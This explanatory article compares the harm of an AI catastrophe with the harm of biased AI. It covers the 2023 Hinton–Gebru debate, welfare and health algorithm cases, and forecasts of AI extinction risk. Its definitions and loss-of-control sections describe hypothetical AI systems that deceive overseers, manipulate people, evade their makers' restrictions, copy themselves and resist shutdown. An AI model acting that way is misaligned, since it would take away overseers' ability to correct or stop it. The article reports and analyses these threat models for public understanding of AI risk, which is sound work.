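# Comparing the harm from an AI catastrophe with the harm from biased or unfair AI

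## What are the two kinds of harm, and who says one matters more?

Public argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is largely about two kinds of harm. AI systems already hurt people by treating them unfairly, as when a hiring tool prefers men's applications or police arrest the wrong person after a mistaken facial recognition match. Some researchers think far more capable systems could one day kill a large part of humanity, either on their own or when used by people who mean harm. Some people conclude that preventing such a disaster should come first because so many more lives are at stake. Their critics, including several who did the early research on unfair AI, reply that this neglects real victims for the sake of imagined ones.

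### Definitions

A fairness harm is a harm or wrong that an AI system causes by treating people or groups unjustly, for example in hiring, credit, welfare, policing or health care. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking because face-recognition software had wrongly matched her to a suspect. She was eight months pregnant, and they held her for 11 hours. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), prosecutors dropped the charges and Woodruff sued.

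Bias is the best-known source of such harm. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) loosely defines it as a pattern in a system's behavior that disproportionately favors or disfavors particular people or groups. But a system can wrong someone without measurably favoring one group over another. Rolling Stone India reports that an older Black woman in Los Angeles, given the pseudonym Mellow, applied for housing through a system that scores homeless people on a "vulnerability index." Caseworkers told her that her score made her ineligible. Several appeals failed, and she got a place only after she cornered a city official at a public event and the official approved a review. Whether or not the scores were biased overall, Mellow had no working way to contest hers.

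An AI catastrophe is an event that AI causes or makes possible and that kills hundreds of millions of people. None has happened. In a hypothetical example, a small group uses an AI system to design a new pathogen and releases it, killing 300 million people.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For most people in the debate, the main example is a takeover by machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, described one on CNN (2023). He said that a system much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them, because it would have learned how from people. It would also know how to program, so it would find ways around its makers' restrictions.

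The two definitions overlap, but an event can meet one without meeting the other. The pathogen that kills 300 million people is an AI catastrophe but probably not an existential one, because more than seven billion people would be left to rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to prevent its overthrow might kill comparatively few people and still count as existential.

### Four quantities in the word "scale"

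People who rank catastrophe first usually say that it wins on scale. The word runs together four things:

- Reach: the number of people a system or event touches, whether or not it harms each of them.
- Severity: how bad the harm is for one person who suffers it.
- Probability: how likely the harm is to happen.
- Duration: how long the harm lasts, both for the victim and in the world.

The reach of a biased system and its error rate don't show how much harm it does. Rolling Stone India reports that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use automated tools in hiring, but that figure doesn't show how many applicants lost a job they should have had. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies face-analysis software, and Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Microsoft, found that software for identifying gender misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, against 0.8 percent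 for white men. The severity of an error depends on what an institution does with the output. Getting someone's gender wrong in a photo album is an insult, but when police software misidentifies someone, that person can spend a night in a cell.

For a catastrophe, almost all the uncertainty is about probability, because the definition sets the severity (death) and the number of victims (hundreds of millions). The pathogen's harm would be less lasting than extinction, since the survivors of a plague can recover.

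The usual way to combine these quantities is expected harm, which is probability multiplied by the number of people harmed and by severity. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an AI catastrophe kills 300 million people, which gives an expected toll of 300,000 deaths. Suppose also that a hiring tool screens 100 million people and is nearly certain to wrongly deny 1 percent of them a job, harming one million people. The second number is larger, but comparing the harms requires deciding how many lost jobs weigh as much as one death. Analysts commonly use the life-year, one year of life for one person, to express both death and lesser losses in the same unit. People disagree about whether injustice can be measured in such a unit at all.

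### The exchange of 2023

The comparison became a public quarrel in May 2023. Hinton had just left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In the CNN interview on May 2, the host Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had supported earlier whistleblowers, such as Gebru, more.

Gebru had by then become one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. She had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper known as *Stochastic Parrots*. *Stochastic Parrots* warned that language models trained on huge amounts of web text absorb and repeat the prejudices in that text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She says Google then fired her, while the company says she resigned.

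Hinton told Tapper that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine," and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He was speaking of the whistleblowers as a group, but the press soon reported the remark as a judgment of Gebru's ideas in particular.

When Rolling Stone asked Hinton that summer whether he stood by it, he said the possibility that digital intelligence will overtake and replace humans is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination." He added that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently." He also said he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had kept silent about her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

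Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, replied within days of the broadcast. She had helped organize Google employees against a military contract and left the company in 2019, by her account under pressure. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me" and called it "stunning" that anyone would say that harms now falling on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are not existential.

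Part of this disagreement is about what "existential risk" means. Bristow and colleagues note that people who work on catastrophe use the term for the extinction of humanity, while their critics also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. A faulty system that cuts someone off from housing can threaten that person's existence without affecting the risk of human extinction, so Hinton and Whittaker could both be right on that point. Whittaker also objects on moral grounds, saying in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else do not matter until then.

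Whittaker also doubted the danger itself. She saw no evidence that large machine-learning models have a spark of consciousness, and pointed out that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument requires a system to be clever and persuasive, but not conscious. As for unplugging the servers, he told a conference that week that machines that cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). That answer works only if systems become far more capable than those of 2023, a premise Whittaker did not accept.

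Gebru objected that talk of AI taking over lets the people who build it escape responsibility. She told The Guardian (2023) three weeks after the broadcast that such talk "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool." She had made the same case before Hinton spoke. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. These go beyond fairness, so a comparison confined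 to fairness leaves out some of the present harms that concern Gebru.

Her claim that the digital minds are imaginary weakens the case for the ranking. Her point about responsibility is sound, but it gives no reason to reject the ranking, because if a company built a system that killed 300 million people, its managers would be as answerable for those deaths as they are for a biased product.

Buolamwini takes a third position in *Unmasking AI* (October 2023), part of which circulated as AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. She objects to ranking the harms, because she argues that telling people hypothetical harms matter more draws money and legislators' attention away from existing ones. She does not oppose preventing deadly AI, and suggests that governments ban lethal autonomous weapons. She adds that companies that say they fear for humanity could prove it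 by not releasing the tools they claim could end it.

The dispute revived in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest from the AI company Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Franzen (2026) recounts both events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Over the next two months, Lennard, Gebru and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick replied that such talk obscures present dangers. Lennard (2026) made the argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Gebru in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), and Mollick in an interview with Mills (2026) for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

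### AI ethics and AI safety

Gebru and Buolamwini belong to a research community usually called AI ethics, which centers on fairness, rights and accountability. The community that works on dangerous or uncontrollable systems calls its field AI safety, or alignment. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory that people worried about extinction later took up. Stereotypically, ethics researchers see social problems and think the technology is overhyped, while safety researchers see technical problems and believe the hype.

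The names "ethics" and "safety" can mislead. Calling one side "ethics" suggests that the other side isn't doing ethics, but the duty to protect future people is also a subject of moral philosophy. If "safety" means only protection from extinction, the name implies that an arrest caused by a false match in a police database is not a safety problem.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have become the most outdated. Bristow and colleagues objected in 2024 that bias and discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, and that failures to control AI could do serious damage within ten years. Forecasts have shortened since. Hubinger's estimate covers one decade, and Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of AI potentially taking over the entire internet in six to twelve months. If these forecasts are right, the "long-term" danger could arrive while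 employers and police forces are still using the software they buy today.

Some people do not fit into either group. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, had warned for years about biased data sets and automated weapons before he signed the pause letter, and O'Brien quotes him calling both the short-term and long-term dangers "very serious." Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern chatbots, runs an AI company and dismisses extinction talk as harmful to practical policy, which puts him in neither camp. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions. Bristow and colleagues do find one disagreement that contributes to many others. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible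 for the foreseeable future. Their paper is a guide to the literature, not a survey of opinion, and it withholds some references as too sensitive, so readers cannot check every attitude it attributes to either side.

### Three claims

"An AI catastrophe matters more than unfair AI" can mean at least three things, and a person can accept one while rejecting the next.

The most limited claim is that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would do more harm than biased or unfair AI. Few people in the debate deny this, but it depends on assuming that unfair treatment and death can be measured on the same scale, and that losses to different people can be added into totals and compared.

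A stronger claim is that the catastrophe's expected harm is greater, which depends on how likely it is and how much harm unfair AI does. Fortune reports that Hinton later gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity once superintelligence exists. That figure would make the claim easy to defend on most ways of counting harm. Anyone who shares Gebru's view that the danger is imaginary will reject the claim, however many deaths the scenario involves.

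The strongest claim is that preventing catastrophe should get priority in money, talent or law. Whether it should depends on how much harm one more unit of money or work would prevent, not on the size of the problem alone. Hinton told CNN that he had no solution and that it was not clear to him that the problem could be solved. If nobody knows how to reduce a danger, the next dollar may do more good against a smaller one that people know how to fix. The claim also assumes that the two causes draw on the same resources, and that expected harm should decide between them even when the victims of unfair AI have a claim of justice against those who wronged them.

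Hinton's statements imply the first claim and, combined with his probabilities, the second. They do not imply the third, since he also called for urgent action on bias. The best-known public warning, a one-sentence statement that he and more than 350 others signed in May 2023, does not make the third claim either. It classes extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger that the whole world should work to reduce, and does not mention bias. Brauner and Chan (2023), who take the extreme risk seriously, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that it is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Buolamwini objects to the third claim, so someone who thinks extinction is possible and far worse than bias could still agree with her.

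## How many people has unfair AI harmed, and how badly?

Nobody has a reliable total for the harm unfair AI has done. Researchers, courts and public inquiries have examined particular systems, a few of which were used on very large numbers of people. Some of these systems used machine learning, which derives a program's rules from past data. Others applied a formula that officials had written, and count as AI only if the term includes simple automation.

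### A health score based on cost

American health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide whom to consider for a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial product. They compared the scores it gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records.

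The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for help, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

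The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients in the top 5 percent of scores went on to cost an average of $35,541, and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to several likely reasons, including that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Lower spending made Black patients look healthier than they were, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

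Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how many places Black patients lost to this bias. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors, who had the final say on many patients, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

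By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* puts the reach of this one algorithm at over 70 million. Biased software has therefore affected hundreds of millions of people, if being scored counts as being affected. Most of them lost nothing, because they were too healthy to qualify under any scoring method or because the bias worked in their favor.

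A rough calculation shows that a tool can score many more people than it harms. The hospital's data cover about 100,000 patient-years (one patient observed for one year), so the top 3 percent contains about 3,000. Raising the Black share of those 3,000 from 17.7 to 46.5 percent would add about 860 Black patient-years, fewer than 1 in 100 of all those scored. At the same rate, the tools would overlook about 1.7 million Black patients a year among all 200 million people. This estimate is only illustrative, because one hospital does not represent the country, other tools may be more or less biased, and a high score did not guarantee a place.

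It is even harder to say how badly the overlooked patients suffered, because the study did not track who was later hospitalized or died. It did find that Black patients had worse-controlled diabetes than White patients with the same score, by a margin that implies a 30 percent difference in death rates. But that gap reflects how ill the patients already were, so it does not show how many deaths places in the program would have prevented. Some of the White patients who got places presumably benefited from them too.

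The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to make the software predict both health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. That change could help future patients, but not those the software had already passed over. Researchers can now find the same fault with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that needed only 1,024 patient records.

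### False debts and fraud accusations

Courts and inquiries have counted victims most carefully in welfare cases. The largest is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system took each recipient's annual income and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the recipient had reported, the system calculated a debt.

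Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and lawfully claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The method is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people who need benefits for part of a year do not have it. The debt notices also added a 10 percent recovery fee, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*.

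Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. Those who paid lost an average of about A$2,000 each. SBS counts 526,000 recipients for almost the same total, so estimates of the number of victims differ by about a fifth even in the best-documented case.

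Some people suffered far more than the average loss. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that people took out loans and drained their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe. The debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the Commission as "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind." *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), from Australia's financial regulator APRA, notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going for almost three more years.

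Compensation has been slow. The government refunded or canceled the debts, and in 2022 it distributed about A$112 million under a first settlement. The Royal Commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations, and the victims' lawyers appealed for more. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose an individual assessment should expect payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them.

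Robodebt used no machine learning, and its formula did not use race or sex. It was unjust to welfare recipients generally, because it left them to disprove debts that the government had no lawful basis for claiming. It may also have harmed some groups more than others. One academic warned that such a system could not allow for the circumstances of Indigenous people in dire poverty, as reported in National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*.

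Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, which its unemployment agency began using in 2013 to detect fraud. MiDAS looked for mismatches between the records of claimants and employers, and it could find a person guilty of fraud without any human review. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum, and seized wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fully automated decisions and found that 93 percent were wrong. Estimates put the total number of people falsely accused at about 40,000. Michigan refunded money it had taken and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. MiDAS, too, followed fixed rules, and the main complaint against it was false accusation, not discrimination between groups.

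The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both machine learning and discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, with Dutch citizenship as one of the inputs. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Over many years they cut off thousands of families, often over small mistakes in paperwork, and demanded that they repay everything they had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents had been wronged. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each.

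The model was not responsible for all 26,000 cases, because some families came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations. Dutch officials and courts also read the law as requiring full repayment even for a minor error. Under a less severe rule, a biased score would have led to an unwelcome inspection instead of financial ruin.

### A hiring lawsuit with no finding yet

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, in 2023. Mobley says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026). His main legal claim is disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) lists the grounds as race,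 age and disability.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes that Workday says could include millions of applicants. In the summer of 2026 the company failed to get the claims under California law dismissed, and Lin refused to let it appeal early on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

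On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and reject the wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's two filings but not the plaintiffs' side. Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. It also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

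The last argument has some force, since most applicants for most jobs fail whether or not software screens them. But it doesn't show that the software is fair, because bias could lower an older applicant's chances without making rejection letters look any different. Testing for bias requires data on which applicants the software scored, how old they were and what happened to their applications. The data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday contain no ages, and their expert did not analyze age. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

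So far, the case has produced large figures for the software's reach but none for any harm it caused. Lin's May 2025 order cites Workday's statement to the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software. That figure is for applications, not people, and includes rejections that had nothing to do with AI.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers can get around the missing data by inventing applicants. In a typical audit, they ask a language model to score many copies of the same résumé, changing only the name to suggest a different race or sex. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the name.

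Tests of bias in résumé screening have given different results depending on the models and method used. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favored White-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11 percent. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five chatbot models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. An, Huang and colleagues estimated that these gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

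Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the leading models they tested showed little bias when given simple prompts. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, favoring Black over White applicants and women over men.

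These audits show that AI hiring tools don't always harm the groups that human employers have tended to disadvantage. The direction of the bias can reverse with a new model or a longer prompt, so it is unreliable to estimate total harm by multiplying one study's effect by the number of job applicants in the world. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact figures are out of date.

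Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that experiments changing only a name can also underestimate the effects of discrimination, because few aspects of a person's race or background are as easy to change. For example, a model that marks down applicants for a gap in employment might disadvantage people with disabilities, and a name test would miss this.

### When many employers use one model

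An applicant turned down by a biased manager can try another company, but applying elsewhere helps less if every company uses the same software.

Suppose a million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30 percent of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, all ten will reject about six people (a million times 0.3 to the tenth power). If the employers all rely on one model that makes the same judgment about a person each time, all ten will reject 300,000 people. The average applicant gets three wrongful rejections either way, so an audit that measured only the error rate would find no difference.

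This is an extreme example, because real employers are rarely fully independent or identical. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, but the company says that the three disputed features came from two developers who trained them on different data. It also says that each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. If that is right, an applicant rejected by one customer may still do well with another. The more than 100 rejections that Mobley claims could come from a shared bias or from a run of bad luck in a crowded job market.

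People who need welfare often have no other agency to turn to. A worker accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS system could not apply to another state agency for unemployment benefits. The only remedy was to appeal, and many did not learn of the accusation in time.

### The human decisions that AI replaced

The effect of introducing an AI hiring system on wrongful rejections is the difference between how many people it wrongly rejects and how many recruiters would have wrongly rejected doing the same job. If the system wrongly rejects 2,000 people and recruiters would have wrongly rejected 3,000, introducing it reduces wrongful rejections by 1,000.

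Human hiring is biased too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the country's largest companies. Employers were about 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively White names. That gap is similar in size to those An and colleagues found, although their study estimated hiring chances from test scores rather than measuring real employers' replies. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. If all the companies adopted the same moderately biased model, hiring might become fairer at the worst companies and less fair at the best.

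AI often advises people instead of replacing them. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to about 90 percent of the time. The doctors in the health study similarly left most of the score's bias in place. Human review therefore does not guarantee that decisions will be as fair as those people make without AI.

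The 2,000 applicants whom the software wrongly rejects may not be among the 3,000 whom recruiters would have wrongly rejected, and some would have got the job under the old process. They may have a complaint of injustice even if the total number of errors has fallen.

### Why there is no total

About 500,000 people were wrongly accused or billed in Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal combined, based on the lowest official count for Robodebt and estimates for the other two. Fixed formulas and rules harmed nearly all of them. If "AI" means machine learning, the figure falls to at most 26,000, and harsh rules caused many of those people's losses as much as the model did.

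These numbers depend more on where investigators could look than on where the harm is. Courts and a Royal Commission could force the Australian government to hand over its records, and everyone it billed had received a letter. Job applicants rarely learn whether software scored them. The patients whom the health algorithm overlooked could not have known that a program had assessed them, and the researchers discovered the bias only because a hospital gave them access to data that companies normally keep secret. As a result, there is almost no count of injuries from the machine-learning systems that reach the most people.

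The hospital calculation suggests that a single kind of tool could harm millions of people each year, but it uses one hospital's data and counts patients who missed an opportunity, not patients known to have become sicker. A worldwide estimate would require the error rates of each system and of the people it replaced, and a record of what happened to the people it misjudged. To compare that estimate with the death toll of a catastrophe, researchers would also have to express a lost job, a false debt of A$2,000 and a suicide in a common unit, such as life-years.

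## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how many could it kill?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of its likelihood come from forecasts by people and, lately, AI models. The history of wars, famines and epidemics provides a rough check on these forecasts.

### Where "hundreds of millions" comes from

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years, as its research director explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Today that would be a little over 800 million people.

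This threshold is stricter than "hundreds of millions." A pathogen that killed 300 million people would not meet it, so forecasts that use it probably understate the chance of an AI catastrophe in the broader sense.

An AI catastrophe could also kill more people than the threshold. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. Together, these answers imply that about one in four AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone. With eight billion people alive, the average catastrophe would then kill at least 2.6 billion (a quarter of eight billion, plus three-quarters of the 800 million threshold). This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

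### The main routes

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an engineered pandemic as one route to catastrophe. AI could reduce the skill needed to design a biological weapon, and because a pathogen copies itself, a few people could cause deaths worldwide.

AI could also cause a catastrophe through war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the example of AI built into autonomous nuclear weapons. They think a flawed, fairly unintelligent system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a brilliant one.

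AI could also disable infrastructure such as power or water systems, through a cyberattack or a mistake. Most of the deaths would probably come later, from hunger and disease, as they often have in past disasters. During the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, for example, drought, famine and disease caused many of the deaths.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. It might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers or resist being shut down. The scenario that worries researchers most begins with AI improving AI faster than people can follow.

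In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents most often expected infrastructure errors and cyberattacks to be the cause, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. That order may not hold for the largest disasters, because a pandemic can spread from person to person, while a power grid failure mostly hurts the people connected to the grid.

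### The estimates

Figures in the table below are medians unless otherwise noted. The first four rows are historical data. The tournament, which ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The survey of AI authors, summarized in *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, is from 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes a study whose organizers deliberately recruited people who disagreed.

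The current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026, and from a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the dashboard and gives the panel's overall estimates.

| Date | Question | Horizon | Sample | Result |
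|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (history) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 30 AI experts; 88 superforecasters | Experts 12%; superforecasters 2.13% |
| 2022 (history) | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 29 AI experts; 88 superforecasters | Experts 3%; superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2023 (history) | Extinction or severe disempowerment of humanity | 100 years | 2,778 AI researchers | Median 5%; mean 14.4% |
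| 2024 (history) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 22 people chosen for their disagreement | Concerned group 20%; skeptical group 0.12% |
| May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Expert panel | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| May–June 2026 | Same, if AI progress is slow | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Expert panel | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Expert panel | 1%; 5%; 10% |
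| September 10, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Four AI models | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
| September 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | 10 years | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Above 10% |

In the panel's slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt.

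The four AI models gave between 1.5 and 7.5 percent for 2050. AI now matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few months or years, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to unusual questions. The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent people would be, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

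Hubinger's figure is the most alarming in the table, and other insiders have given similar ones. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calling an extinction risk of at least 10 percent "ridiculously high." Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave no number. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die." Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

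### Why the estimates differ so much

The expert panel estimated a 2 percent chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that it will cause human extinction within ten years is more than five times as high.

Published estimates differ partly because they cover different events, such as extinction, disempowerment or the death of a tenth of humanity, and people often confuse these when they repeat a number. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly." The Forecasting Research Institute later cited this as a 25 percent chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports chances above 10 percent by 2030 for many separate risks, but its threshold for catastrophe is only one million deaths or $100 billion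 in losses.

The format of a question can greatly change the answer. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament asked the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5 percent with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. Few people have practice with such small probabilities, so their answers to a single question are not very informative.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Only 17 percent of the AI researchers invited to a 2022 survey answered it, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply. Laboratory staff may know about unreleased systems, but some of them chose their jobs because they already feared the technology. Still, concern extends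 beyond a few laboratories. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

People also start from different beliefs about how AI works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. About 40 percent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent about what will happen, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to advance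 gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but these results fit the 22-person study, in which months of structured discussion did little to bring the two sides closer.

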